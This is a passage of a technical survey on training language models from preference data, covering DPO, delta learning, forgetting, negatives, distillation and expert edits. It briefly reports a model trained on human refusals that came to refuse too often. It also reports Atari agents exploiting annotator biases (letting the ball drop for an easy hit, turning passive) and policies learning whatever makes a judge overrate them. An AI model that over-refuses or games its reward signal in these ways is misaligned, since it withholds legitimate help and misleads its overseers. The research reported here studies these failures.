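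A second experiment varied the quality of the positive responses separately from the reward gap between positives and negatives. With the gap held at about 3.5 points, better positives raised the AlpacaEval score by 8.7 points, from 24.3 to 33.0. With a gap of about 1.4, they raised it by 7.1 points, from 21.3 to 28.4. When only the negatives changed, a wider gap added just 1.4 points in one comparison and 0.8 in the other.

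These changes differed in size, so comparing them per point of reward is fairer. By that measure, better positives added 2.3 to 4.0 points on AlpacaEval, and a wider gap added 0.3 to 0.9. The advantage was smaller on other tests. At the larger gap, better positives added 3.0 points on MMLU and 0.7 on GSM8K.

### Learning from two weak answers

Other experiments suggest that the positives needn't be good. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two responses, even if both are worse than what it already writes.

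The simplest test measured the number of bold section headings per answer. Llama 3.2 3B averaged 5.9. SFT on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, because the model imitated them. DPO on pairs where the preferred answer had three headings and the rejected one had two raised the average to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the preference lowered the average to 1.1. When both answers in each pair had three headings, DPO hardly changed the model's average.

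Training had amplified whatever distinguished the positives from the negatives, far beyond anything in the data. The same effect made an excellent answer more likely in the earlier example of training on "good over fair". It can let the model surpass its examples if the difference is quality, but it can also make the model exaggerate a habit of style to an absurd degree if that is the difference.

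Geng and colleagues then trained the same SFT version of Tülu 3 that Pan and colleagues had trained. They used pairs of answers from small models and always treated the larger model's answer as the better one. The table gives average scores on 11 tests. Before this training, the model scored 57.2.

| Source of the pairs | Score of the model that wrote the positives | Tülu 3 after DPO |
|---|---|---|
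| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Tülu 3's original preference data | Several much stronger models | 63.0 |

The best of the weak datasets matched the original, whose GPT-4o labels alone cost about $10,000. SFT on weak answers hurt performance. In a separate test on UltraFeedback pairs from older models, SFT on the positives lowered Llama 3.1 8B's average score from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5.

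GPT-4o agreed with the labels on only 80.5% of the Qwen 3B pairs, but relabelling the pairs with GPT-4o gave a slightly lower average of 62.9. Wrong labels in about a fifth of the pairs therefore did little harm, as long as the positives were better on average.

Geng and colleagues prove a version of this for simple linear classifiers. Each model can be pictured as an arrow of length one, whose accuracy depends on how closely it points towards the truth. If the better teacher's arrow extends 0.3 in the true direction and the worse teacher's extends 0.1, the difference between them extends 0.2 in that direction, however weak both teachers are. The difference also contains the teachers' errors, but in a space with many dimensions these are usually almost unrelated to the student's own errors. The student can therefore improve on both teachers, provided training stops before it learns too many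 of their errors.

### Whether the two results conflict

Geng and colleagues also trained on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. Performance rose with the gap in quality between the paired models, then levelled off at a gap of about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale. The quality of the positives mattered too, but only until they were about as good as the policy's own answers.

This could explain much of the apparent conflict. The smallest average gap in Pan and colleagues' experiments was 1.34 points of reward. If those scores follow the Bradley-Terry model, the better response would be preferred 79% of the time, so all their gaps may already have been wide enough. Their low-ranked positives may also have been worse than what Tülu 3 could already write. In that case, switching to the best positives would have raised quality past the level at which it stops mattering.

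The two studies still partly disagree. In Pan and colleagues' data, the best positives beat the high-ranked ones by 5.6 points on AlpacaEval. That test measures which answer a language model prefers, and it was only one of the 11 tests in the other study. Excellent positives may improve the style and content of chat answers more than they improve knowledge or mathematics.

Delta learning doesn't help when developers pair a weak expert's answers with those of a policy that already writes better ones, because the labels then favor the worse answers. In one control experiment, training Llama 3.1 8B to prefer a smaller Llama's answers to its own lowered its average score from 63.9 to 63.2, while training it on the reverse preference raised the score to 64.3. Developers with only a weak expert would do better to pair its answers with those of an even weaker source.

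### Positives the model would hardly ever write

A good positive can still be costly to learn from if it is very unlike the model's own writing. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Index SLM Technical Report*, describe such a case from Bilibili, a Chinese video company. Its team used DPO to teach a chat model with 1.9 billion parameters to refuse unsafe requests, and compared two kinds of positive:

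- In one version, people wrote the refusals, and the negatives were the model's own answers after SFT.
- In the other, a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) told the SFT model to refuse, and its own refusals became the positives.

Training on human refusals made the model refuse too often and lose other abilities, while training on its own refusals had neither effect. The human refusals had high perplexity, meaning the SFT model gave their words low probabilities. The team gives no figures, so the size of the difference is unknown.

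Suppose a human-written refusal and the model's own refusal are each 40 tokens long. If the model gives each token a probability of 0.1 in the human refusal and 0.6 in its own, their log-probabilities are about −92 and −20. Training would have to raise the human refusal's log-probability by about 72 to make it as likely as the model's own. Much of that change would teach the model a person's wording, which has nothing to do with which requests it should refuse. A refusal in the model's own words differs from its usual answer mainly in the decision to refuse.

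This method only works if each pair contains one refusal and one non-refusal. In the earlier experiment where training on a model's own responses made refusals rarer, most pairs contained two refusals. The method also requires a model that can already refuse when told to, whereas an expert can demonstrate something the model can't do under any instruction.

### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

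Larger studies measure how much a model forgets when it trains on answers it didn't generate. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on one task at a time, such as instruction-following or Countdown, then tested them on the other tasks as well as on competition mathematics and safety. They compared SFT on correct answers from Llama 3.3 70B, SFT on correct answers the model itself generated before training, and GRPO, which keeps sampling from the policy during training.

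GRPO caused little forgetting, while SFT on the model's own early answers caused more, even when the gain on the target task was similar. SFT on the larger model's answers could improve instruction-following more than GRPO did, but it caused even more forgetting. Having the model generate its training data once was therefore not enough to keep forgetting low. When Chen and colleagues had the model generate new answers at the start of each pass, SFT caused substantially less forgetting, and this required less sampling than refreshing the data at every step.

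A simulation illustrates a possible reason why reinforcement learning forgets less than SFT. The simulated policy has two peaks of probability, one for old skills and one for the new task. Training on outside examples, as SFT does, first stretches the new peak and then draws probability from the old one. Training on the policy's own samples, as reinforcement learning does, mostly moves the new peak. SFT lost 12% of the overlap with the old skills, while reinforcement learning left them largely intact. When the policy had only one peak, reinforcement learning forgot slightly more than SFT, so the protection depends on the policy having a separate peak to move.

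Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that forgetting depends on how far training moves the model from its starting point. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in one phrasing 50% of the time, correctly in another phrasing 1% of the time, and incorrectly 49% of the time. Keeping only its correct answers would give a policy that uses the two phrasings 98% and 2% of the time. Its KL divergence from the starting model is $\log(1/0.51)$, or 0.67. An expert who always uses the rare phrasing is just as accurate, but copying that expert gives a divergence of $\log(1/0.01)$, or 4.6. Shenfeld et al. prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards finds the fully correct policy closest to the starting model.

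The divergence from the starting model to the trained one, measured on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in language models. In the image experiment, SFT on correct labels constructed to stay as close as possible to the starting model caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Training on outside data therefore need not cause forgetting if the data require little unnecessary change to the model.

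Another experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues bears on the role of negatives. They trained a model on science questions in four ways.

| Positives | Negatives | Method | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy's correct answers | The policy's wrong answers | GRPO | Low |
| The policy's correct answers | None | A simple form of reinforcement learning | Low |
| Outside answers | None | SFT | High |
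| Outside answers | Wrong answers from another model | SimPO, a relative of DPO | High |

Negatives made little difference, and the source of the positives appeared to decide the result. The experiment didn't test the combination that SPIN and DITTO use, outside positives with the policy's own wrong answers. Since fresh negatives nearly cancel out on average, training on that combination would probably cause about as much forgetting as SFT, except that the reference model and the shrinking DPO weight would limit it. DITTO's loss of programming ability is consistent with this.

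### Evidence against a simple rule

Work on robots supports the link between outside data and forgetting. In *VLA-OPD* (2026), policies trained by SFT on recorded demonstrations lost nearly all their success on some tasks outside the training set, while those trained on their own attempts largely kept it.

However, *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) reports that ordinary SFT can also learn without forgetting if developers choose its settings for both learning and retention. Poor tuning may not fully explain the earlier findings by Shenfeld and colleagues, since they compared the best results from dozens of settings.

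*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) studies distillation, in which a student model learns from a stronger teacher. It changes only which model generates the training text, and finds that using the student's own text does not consistently lead to higher accuracy or less forgetting. One possible reason is that the same teacher sets the target in both cases, so the student ends up about equally far from the original model.

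*Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning can also make policies lose the ability to answer prompts they had mastered, even when the set of prompts never changes. Once a policy always answers a prompt correctly, that prompt provides no training signal under GRPO, and updates for other prompts can erode the policy's ability to answer it.

How far training moves a model from its starting point therefore seems to predict forgetting better than whether the data are on-policy. Training on expert answers tends to move the model further, but careful training settings can reduce the distance.

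Developers can also protect old skills directly. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) finds that mixing in pretraining data greatly reduces forgetting, and that a language model can generate an approximation of that data itself. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) applies both ideas to Nemotron 3 Super, an open model from Nvidia. The model trains on outside examples to learn new tasks, along with some of its original training data and text from the unmodified model to help it keep its old skills.

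### Nearly correct and clearly wrong negatives

Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization*, tested which negatives help in mathematics. Their method, CBPO, gives each response its own target instead of comparing two responses. The target comes from the same formula as DPO:

$$\log\pi_{\text{target}}(y\mid x)=\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)+\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}-\log Z(x)$$

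The loss is the squared distance between the policy's log-probability and this target. A program gives a correct solution a reward of 1, a wrong but readable answer 0.1 and an unreadable one 0. DPO avoids computing $Z(x)$, but CBPO estimates it from 24 responses that the reference model generates before training.

If the reference model solves a problem half the time and gives unreadable answers otherwise, $\log Z$ is 4.31 at the paper's β of 0.2. The log-probability of each correct solution should rise by 0.69, which doubles its probability, and the log-probability of each unreadable answer should fall by 4.31. The loss stops pushing an unreadable answer down once it has fallen that far, whereas DPO sets no such floor.

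The main experiment trained Qwen3-1.7B on 16,254 problems. Each problem had two correct solutions from a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and the researchers added one wrong solution of a particular kind from the same model. Accuracy is the average over four sets of test problems. "Solved at least once" is the share of problems with at least one correct answer in 32 attempts.

| Added negative | Accuracy | Solved at least once |
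|---|---|---|
| None | 43.16% | 66.69% |
| Nearly correct | 45.18% | 70.61% |
| Clearly invalid | 42.64% | 62.66% |
| Wrong but readable final answer | 44.80% | 68.91% |
| No readable final answer | 43.19% | 66.59% |

Using nearly correct solutions, which had mostly valid derivations with one local error, such as a mistake in the last step, raised accuracy by 2.0 points. Using clearly invalid solutions, with unsupported or incoherent reasoning, lowered accuracy by 0.5 points and the share of problems solved at least once by 4.0 points. Each figure comes from a single run, but accuracy varied by only about 0.02 points across five runs of the main configuration, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

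The model can learn from a nearly correct negative where a plausible solution goes wrong, while an incoherent one mostly trains it to avoid text it might never have written. With two correct solutions held fixed, accuracy rose from 43.16% to 44.56% when one negative of mixed type was added, but fell to 44.11% with two.

These results may not hold for DPO on chat data, where Pan and colleagues' worst negatives worked better than their high-ranked ones. A nearly correct mathematical solution is still wrong, but a high-ranked chat answer may be as good as the positive. The risk of likelihood displacement in DPO is also greater when the two responses are similar, whereas CBPO sets a separate target for the correct solution.

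As the policy improves, sampling from it produces nearly correct negatives without extra effort. It also produces more fully correct responses, which the method can't distinguish from the nearly correct ones without a check. The negatives in Cheng and colleagues' comparison came from the DeepSeek model, so the comparison doesn't measure how well the policy's own nearly correct responses would work as negatives.

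### Negatives that are old or too good

Old samples helped CBPO. The table shows accuracy when the program kept the policy's samples for different numbers of rounds.

| Samples kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Latest round | 43.07% |
| Last 4 rounds | 43.30% |
| Last 16 rounds | 43.60% |
| All rounds | 44.56% |

In self-play with DPO, old negatives can push the policy past the expert. CBPO avoids this because a response's target depends on its reward and the reference model, not on when the policy generated it. Old samples can also help the policy recover lost skills. Among those more than 16 updates old, 75% of the samples furthest from their targets were correct solutions. Concentrating training on that group raised accuracy to 45.16%, compared with 44.49% when training drew evenly from samples of all ages. This benefit depends on a checker that marks old solutions as right or wrong, because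 self-play would count them all as negatives.

A negative can also be too good, even when the positive is better. Geng and colleagues trained Tülu 3 on 21 datasets, and only two left it worse than before. In those two, the positives came from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and the negatives from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter versions. The probabilities of both responses fell during training, and the researchers suspect the model was learning to avoid good behaviour. The policy's own samples are safer in this respect, because on average they can't be better than the policy.

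Some negatives are better than the positives they are paired with, so those pairs are mislabeled. The delta learning experiments suggest that this does little harm as long as it affects only about a fifth of the pairs.

### Mixing the sources

Pan and colleagues tested what happens when 10% or 20% of an UltraFeedback dataset has rejected responses from the policy.

| Positives | On-policy share | AlpacaEval 2.0 | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
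|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0% | 34.5 | 80.8 | 58.6 |
| Good | 10% | 39.4 | 82.2 | 56.7 |
| Good | 20% | 39.2 | 81.9 | 56.4 |
| Poor | 0% | 25.8 | 79.3 | 56.1 |
| Poor | 10% | 27.7 | 80.0 | 56.2 |
| Poor | 20% | 27.4 | 79.6 | 56.2 |

Making 10% of the data on-policy added 4.9 points on AlpacaEval with good positives but only 1.9 with poor ones, and raising the share to 20% added nothing more. They conclude that on-policy data amplify good positives but can't make up for poor ones. The contrast is smaller in relative terms. On-policy data increased the gain over the starting model's score of 12.7 by 22% with good positives and 15% with poor ones. The scores without on-policy data also match those for two combinations, best over low and low over worst, that differ in their negatives as well as their positives, so the positives may not explain the whole contrast.

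With good positives, the small share also did better than the run that used only fresh samples as negatives, which scored 37.6. Having both kinds of negative may help, since the existing ones carry information from a reward model and the policy's samples show its current mistakes. But on-policy data lowered the TruthfulQA score by about two points with good positives, and the experiment stopped at 20%.

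CBPO allows a broader comparison because it can train on responses from any source with the same loss. The table shows accuracy, then the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts.

| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Expert solutions and the starting model's samples | 38.3% / 55.8% | 62.7% / 68.4% |
| Current policy's samples | 41.8% / 63.0% | 68.5% / 75.4% |
| Starting, earlier and current policies' samples | 42.7% / 64.6% | 69.3% / 75.3% |
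| All of these | 44.6% / 68.5% | 72.8% / 79.2% |

Training on the policy's own samples helped more than training on the expert's solutions, but using both worked best. An automatic checker scored every response, so the expert wasn't the only source of information about quality.

Combining solutions from several experts also improved accuracy. On a smaller set of problems, solutions from DeepSeek models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters led to accuracies of 42.8%, 43.7% and 44.3%, and combining all three led to 45.0%. The combined dataset was three times as large, so the gain may come partly from having more data.

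### Losing variety

Training a model on its own answers can make those answers more alike. Suppose 1% of its correct solutions use an unusual method, and each round of training keeps 100 correct solutions. The chance that none of them uses the unusual method is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. If none does, training makes the method rarer, so it is less likely to appear in the next round. The loss comes from finite sampling, because with unlimited samples the correct solutions would keep their relative frequencies even after wrong answers were removed. A judge that prefers one style speeds up the loss.

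The evidence that training on a model's own responses reduces variety is mixed. In the online mathematics runs of Lanchantin and colleagues, the policy's choice of tokens became much less varied. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, training on the current policy's samples led to higher accuracy than training on expert solutions, and to a larger share of problems solved at least once. That share could have fallen even as accuracy rose if the policies had settled on a few methods. Neither measure captures variety in wording or opinion.

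A model that stays close to its starting point also keeps its gaps. For example, chatbots rarely give traditional answers. Demonstrations can fill such gaps if the experts differ from one another, but DPO with a small β can exaggerate a single expert's habits.

### What each source offers

Zhao and colleagues describe using outside responses to make a model capable of useful new behaviour, and the model's own responses to improve behaviour it already shows. The table applies this distinction to the main choices.

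| Source | Quality | Coverage | Variety | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations by people | Can exceed the policy's | Can include answers the policy never gives | Depends on how many people write, and how they differ | High for each response | Forgetting, and copying of irrelevant wording |
| Demonstrations by a stronger model | Usually above the policy's | Beyond the policy, though some answers may be impossible for it to learn | One model's habits, unless several models contribute | Generation, done once | Forgetting, and copying of the other model's mistakes |
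| Pairs from two weaker models | May be low, if one model is clearly better | Only what the weaker models write | Limited to those models' habits | Low, with no judge | Exaggeration of any consistent difference |
| The policy's samples, ranked by a judge | Limited at first by the policy's best answers | Only what the policy can already produce | May shrink over many rounds | Repeated sampling and judging | Learning the judge's mistakes |
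| The policy's responses to a special instruction | As good as the policy can manage when told what to do | Abilities the policy has but seldom uses | Limited to the policy's own style | Low | Failure if the policy can't follow the instruction |
| The policy's samples as negatives for demonstrations | Match the policy's current level | Current mistakes, along with some good answers | Follows the policy's own | Repeated sampling, with no judge | Penalizing answers as good as the expert's |

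## Asking the expert about the model's own responses

When a demonstration serves as the positive in a pair, the policy's response counts as worse even if the expert would have been happy with it. An expert who sees the response can tell whether it is wrong, and sometimes where. Suppose the prompt is "Why does pasta take longer to cook in the mountains?" and the model answers, "Water boils at a higher temperature there, so the pasta cooks more slowly." The expert can judge this answer in three ways:

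- **Preference query:** The expert compares it with another of the model's answers, such as "Mountain air is cold and cools the pot", and picks the better one. The choice doesn't reveal that both are wrong.
- **Correction:** The expert changes "higher" to "lower" and leaves the rest.
- **On-policy distillation:** The expert is another model, the teacher, which reports how probable it finds each word of the answer. It finds "higher" improbable.

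### Preferences and demonstrations in Atari games

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained an agent on nine video games without showing it the score. Training combined demonstrations with preference queries:

1. The policy learns to imitate a few games by an experienced player.
2. The policy plays, and an annotator compares pairs of 1.7-second clips of its play.
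3. A reward model learns from the comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry model.
4. The policy trains against the reward model, the annotator compares new clips, and the reward model learns from those too. This step repeats 500 times.

In most runs, a program took the annotator's place and preferred the clip with the higher score.

About 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. In Pong, the human player lost by 8 points on average, while the trained agent won by 19. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where points are rare, the agent made no progress when trained on preferences without demonstrations. The untrained agent hardly ever did anything worth preferring, so it could learn little from the comparisons. Demonstrations could also lower the agent's score. In Enduro, a racing game in which the player averaged 641 points, the agent scored about 1,200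 with demonstrations and 1,600 without them.

Some runs added pairs based on the same assumption as SPIN and DITTO. The program paired clips of the policy's early play with random clips from the demonstrations and labelled the demonstrations as better. This helped in the three games where points are hardest to find but hurt in Breakout, where the demonstrator never used the best strategy, sending the ball behind the wall of bricks.

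### Demonstrations that narrow the search

The annotator in those experiments compared randomly chosen clips, many of which were of little use for training the reward model. *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi, 2025) uses demonstrations to choose which comparisons to make. Its algorithm, BRIDGE, first trains a policy to imitate the expert, then keeps only policies that behave similarly to that one. It measures similarity by the Hellinger distance between the policies' distributions over whole sequences of situations and actions, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. The maximum allowed distance shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations, so quadrupling the demonstrations halves it.

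For each query, BRIDGE picks the two remaining policies whose comparison should be most informative. These policies differ most in features whose value to the expert is still uncertain, or visit situations that the algorithm has little data on. The expert compares one attempt by each, and BRIDGE discards policies that are now unlikely to be the best. If the demonstrations about pasta were all correct but varied in length, a query would compare a long correct answer with a short correct one and leave out answers that get the boiling point wrong.

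Regret is the total reward lost over $T$ queries because the compared policies fall short of the best one. Macuglia and colleagues prove that, up to constants and logarithmic factors, it is at most

$$\sqrt{T\,\log\!\Big(1+\frac Tn\Big)}+\sqrt{\frac{T}{n\,\gamma_{\min}}}$$

Here $\gamma_{\min}$ is the probability of the rarest step the expert takes. With 200 queries and $\gamma_{\min}=0.1$, increasing the number of demonstrations from 20 to 2,000 lowers the expression from about 32 to 5. But for a language model, every partial response is a separate situation. If an expert gave a 50-token answer in which each token had probability one half, $\gamma_{\min}$ would be about $10^{-15}$, and the bound would be too large to be useful.

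The theorem also assumes that the expert is optimal, which is why regret falls to zero with unlimited demonstrations. It shows how demonstrations can reduce the number of queries needed, but it doesn't address how queries could make a policy better than the expert.

BRIDGE had lower regret than imitation alone or preferences alone in two small artificial worlds and two simulated robot tasks. The preferences were computed from the true reward. In one of the artificial worlds, 10 demonstrations ruled out almost no policies, while 1,000 ruled out 92%. When 20% of the expert's actions were replaced with random ones, 1,000 demonstrations ruled out only 5%. The robot tasks used a simplified version of the algorithm that compared the current best policy with a random alternative, so those results support the general approach but not the exact rule for choosing queries.

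### Combining old comparisons with new ones

*Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) combines online training with labelled pairs that developers may already have. Its method, HPO, is unrelated to Song and colleagues' HyPO, despite the shared name. In each round, the current policy and a mixture of earlier policies each answer a prompt, and a judge picks the better answer. The policy then trains with the DPO loss on all the new pairs and a sample of the existing ones. An extra term lowers the probability of responses that earlier policies often gave, which encourages exploration.

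The gain is easiest to see when $d$ known features determine the reward. Suppose the old pairs say almost nothing about $d_{\text{hyb}}$ of the $d$ directions in feature space. After $T$ new comparisons, the policy's shortfall is at most on the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{d\cdot d_{\text{hyb}}}{T}}$$

In the worst case, any method that uses only new comparisons has a shortfall of at least about $\sqrt{d^2/T}$. If the old pairs leave 25 of 100 directions uncovered, HPO should need about a quarter as many new comparisons. But HPO's bound also includes a factor of $Re^{2R}$, where $R$ is the largest possible reward. At $R=3$, this factor is about 1,200, so the theorem is more useful for understanding how the number of comparisons needed grows than for estimating the actual reduction.

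HPO's guarantee holds even if the old responses include none that the best policy would give, whereas guarantees for purely offline training usually require the data to cover that policy. The condition on the labels is stricter, because the proof treats every pair, old or new, as the result of a Bradley-Terry comparison based on the same reward. A pair in which the demonstration wins automatically doesn't meet this condition. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) addresses a related problem by modelling how competent the raters behind old preference data were.

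Bose and colleagues tested HPO only in a simulation with 500 possible responses. Starting from 500 old pairs, HPO came closer to the best policy than purely online or offline methods did with the same total number of comparisons.

### Corrections of the model's text

A correction shows both that a response needs changing and what the expert would change. When Meta collected preferences for Llama 3, annotators could edit the response they had chosen. The edited version then ranked above the chosen response, which ranked above the rejected one.

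Users of writing and coding assistants already make such edits because they need the result. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to learn from these edits. In the pasta example, the corrected sentence can serve as a demonstration for SFT, or as the positive in a DPO pair with the original as the negative. Reinforcement learning can instead use the size of the edit, here one word out of 13, as a penalty.

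These methods differ most when users fix only some of a response's faults. Misra and colleagues prove that if a user's edit produces the ideal response at least 30% of the time, whatever the model wrote, the edited responses are at most 70% as far from the ideal distribution as the originals. SFT copies the edited responses, so it can keep the remaining error no matter how many edits it trains on. DPO learns the direction of the change and, in theory, can reach the ideal policy from partial edits, provided the pairs cover the possible responses well and users' edits follow a rule equivalent to the Bradley-Terry model.

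The experiments tested SFT and DPO with a Qwen 3 model acting as the user. Its hidden preferences, such as bullet points or a professional greeting, depended on the kind of text. A thorough editor applied all of them, while a partial editor applied a random selection. Llama 3.1 8B was trained on 20,000 edited summaries or 10,000 edited emails. The table shows how much a thorough editor changed the trained model's new responses, as a share of their length, so lower is better.

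| Training | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT on the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO, edited over original | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

As the theory predicts, SFT worked much better with thorough edits than with partial ones, and DPO did better than SFT when the edits were partial. But when the edits were thorough, DPO alone made summaries worse than no training did. Adding the SFT term to DPO gave by far the best summaries but didn't help with emails. Both versions of DPO tended to produce models that repeated themselves until they reached the length limit, and Misra and colleagues cut off the repetition before scoring.

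Real users may edit less consistently than a language model following a list of preferences. Very small edits are also risky with DPO because the original and edited responses are almost identical, and Razin and colleagues found that similar pairs cause the most likelihood displacement.

### A teacher's probabilities

Researchers usually call the policy in on-policy distillation the student. For each token $y_t$ that the student writes, the feedback is

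$$d_t=\log\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ is everything the student has written so far. Training makes tokens with positive feedback more likely and tokens with negative feedback less likely.

Suppose that after "Water boils at a", the student gives "higher" a probability of 0.7 and "lower" 0.3, while the teacher gives them 0.05 and 0.95. The feedback is −2.64 if the student writes "higher" and +1.15 if it writes "lower". Averaged over the student's choices, it is −1.50, which is the negative of the KL divergence of the student from the teacher at that point. The student's samples come with new information about the expert, unlike unrated negatives, which cancel out on average when they are fresh.

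The teacher's feedback can become misleading after the student makes a mistake. If the student has written that water boils at a higher temperature, the teacher may predict that the pasta will cook "more quickly". If the teacher then gives "slowly" a probability of 0.4 and the student gives it 0.8, the feedback on "slowly" is −0.69, although the pasta does cook more slowly. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) finds that the teacher's feedback becomes less reliable later in a response.

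### Better teachers, worse students

Ma (2026), in *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation*, measured how much distillation hurts the student's performance and how much this depends on the teacher. The student, Qwen3.5-9B, was tested on 172 programming problems, scored from 0 to 100 with partial credit. One teacher was a copy of the student already improved by reinforcement learning, and the other two were stronger Qwen models. Each run lasted ten updates.

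| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Student's score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting student) | | 7.1 |
| The student's copy after reinforcement learning | 14.7 | 13.0 to 14.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 30.4 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 35.0 | 3.1 to 3.4 |

With the stronger teachers, the student's reasoning shrank from about 57,000 tokens per problem to between 1,400 and 3,800. Of the teachers tested, the one that helped gave the student's original reasoning the highest probability. Ma then predicted that the same would hold in competition mathematics. A 1.5-billion-parameter student rose from 47.4% to 55.2% with an improved copy of itself as the teacher, but only to 48.2% with a stronger 32-billion-parameter teacher. Both successful teachers were derived from their students, so the experiments don't show whether an unrelated teacher with equally high probabilities would work.

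The distillation took about 57 GPU-hours, but creating the successful programming teacher took an estimated 1,243. Direct reinforcement learning reached 10.2 with slightly more training tokens than the distillation used. Distillation therefore takes little compute if a suitable teacher exists, but building one just to train another model of the same size would be pointless. A better use is to combine specialists. *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra was distilled from more than ten specialized teachers. It also cites the Qwen3 team's estimate that distillation took about a tenth of the GPU-hours of reinforcement learning.

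Sampling fresh responses from the student throughout training isn't always worth the time. In *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (2026), the teacher's scoring took only about 6–10% of each training step, and generating the student's responses took most of the rest. In *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) avoided most of that work by having the initial student generate all the responses once and the teacher score them once. This gave better results than fresh sampling for 14 of 17 pairs of models and made training up to 11.4 times faster.

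The advantage of fixed responses was largest where student and teacher initially favoured different tokens. In one such pair, a 4-billion-parameter student rose from 18.3% to 57.4% in competition mathematics with fixed responses, but only to 44.9% with fresh ones. In another pair, whose most likely tokens overlapped by 89%, both methods reached 74.1%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a mismatched student's fresh responses grow longer and less like what the teacher would write, so the teacher's feedback on them gets worse. Responses written by the teacher didn't work as well as the initial student's, so it mattered that the student had written the text, even though it didn't have to be recent.

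The evidence conflicts on whether SFT on the teacher's responses should come first. Li and colleagues recommend it for mismatched pairs, but Zhao and colleagues found that it lowered the final results of training on fixed responses. In Ma's programming experiment, with different training settings, starting with SFT avoided the collapse, but the student's final average was 7.7, barely above where it began.

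*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) adds corrections to distillation by giving incorrect responses a critique and a rewrite. This makes later steps slower, but the run reached its selected checkpoint in 40 steps instead of 80 and used 17.2 GPU-hours, 42% as many as plain distillation.

### Which judgments can take a policy past the expert

Preference queries offer the clearest way to improve on the demonstrations, because recognizing a better response takes less skill than producing one. An annotator who plays Pong badly can still see who won the point. The reward model can therefore score some of the policy's behaviour above anything in the demonstrations, and training can make that behaviour more common. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) similarly distinguishes a reward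 designed only to imitate the demonstrator from one that extrapolates beyond the demonstrator. The annotator's ability to tell good responses from better ones then limits improvement, as does the range of behaviour the policy tries.

When experts correct a model's responses, SFT on the edited text trains the model to match what they wrote, while DPO can push the model further in the direction of their edits, whether or not those edits were improvements. Geng and colleagues found that DPO extended the difference between answers in this way when they trained on pairs of weak answers.

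Distillation aims no higher than the teacher, because its loss is lowest when student and teacher are identical. It can even undo progress. When Li and colleagues took a model that had improved through reinforcement learning and used its earlier version as the teacher, the model fell back almost exactly to its old level. A larger teacher from the same family lowered the student's score to about the same level, even though that teacher had scored slightly higher than the student. SPIN is similarly limited to matching the expert's distribution, but a teacher's probabilities can move the student towards its target much faster, whether or not that improves the student.

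### Human time and judges' mistakes

A comparison takes little time but conveys at most one bit of information. Ibarz and colleagues assume a rate of 750 comparisons an hour, so the 6,800 in their longest runs would take about nine hours. Their demonstrations amounted to 12 to 84 minutes of play per game and typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. Edits take no extra time if the user would have made them anyway. Automated judges save human time but can still be expensive, as GPT-4o's labels for Tülu 3 were.

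Random mistakes do limited harm. If a response should win 90% of comparisons and the annotator reverses 10% of the results at random, it still wins 82%. Human annotators in the Atari experiments mislabelled 5–10% of pairs, which made a serious difference only in Montezuma's Revenge.

Consistent mistakes are worse because more labels reinforce them. In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotator penalized deaths, which don't affect the score, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the annotator cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes let the ball drop to get an easy hit after the restart.

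Training also favours responses that the judge overrates. Suppose 100 responses are equally good and the judge's errors follow a normal distribution. The highest-scoring response is then the one with the largest error in its favour, on average about 2.5 standard deviations. A policy that learns from this response learns whatever made the judge misjudge it, and repeats it more often in later responses.

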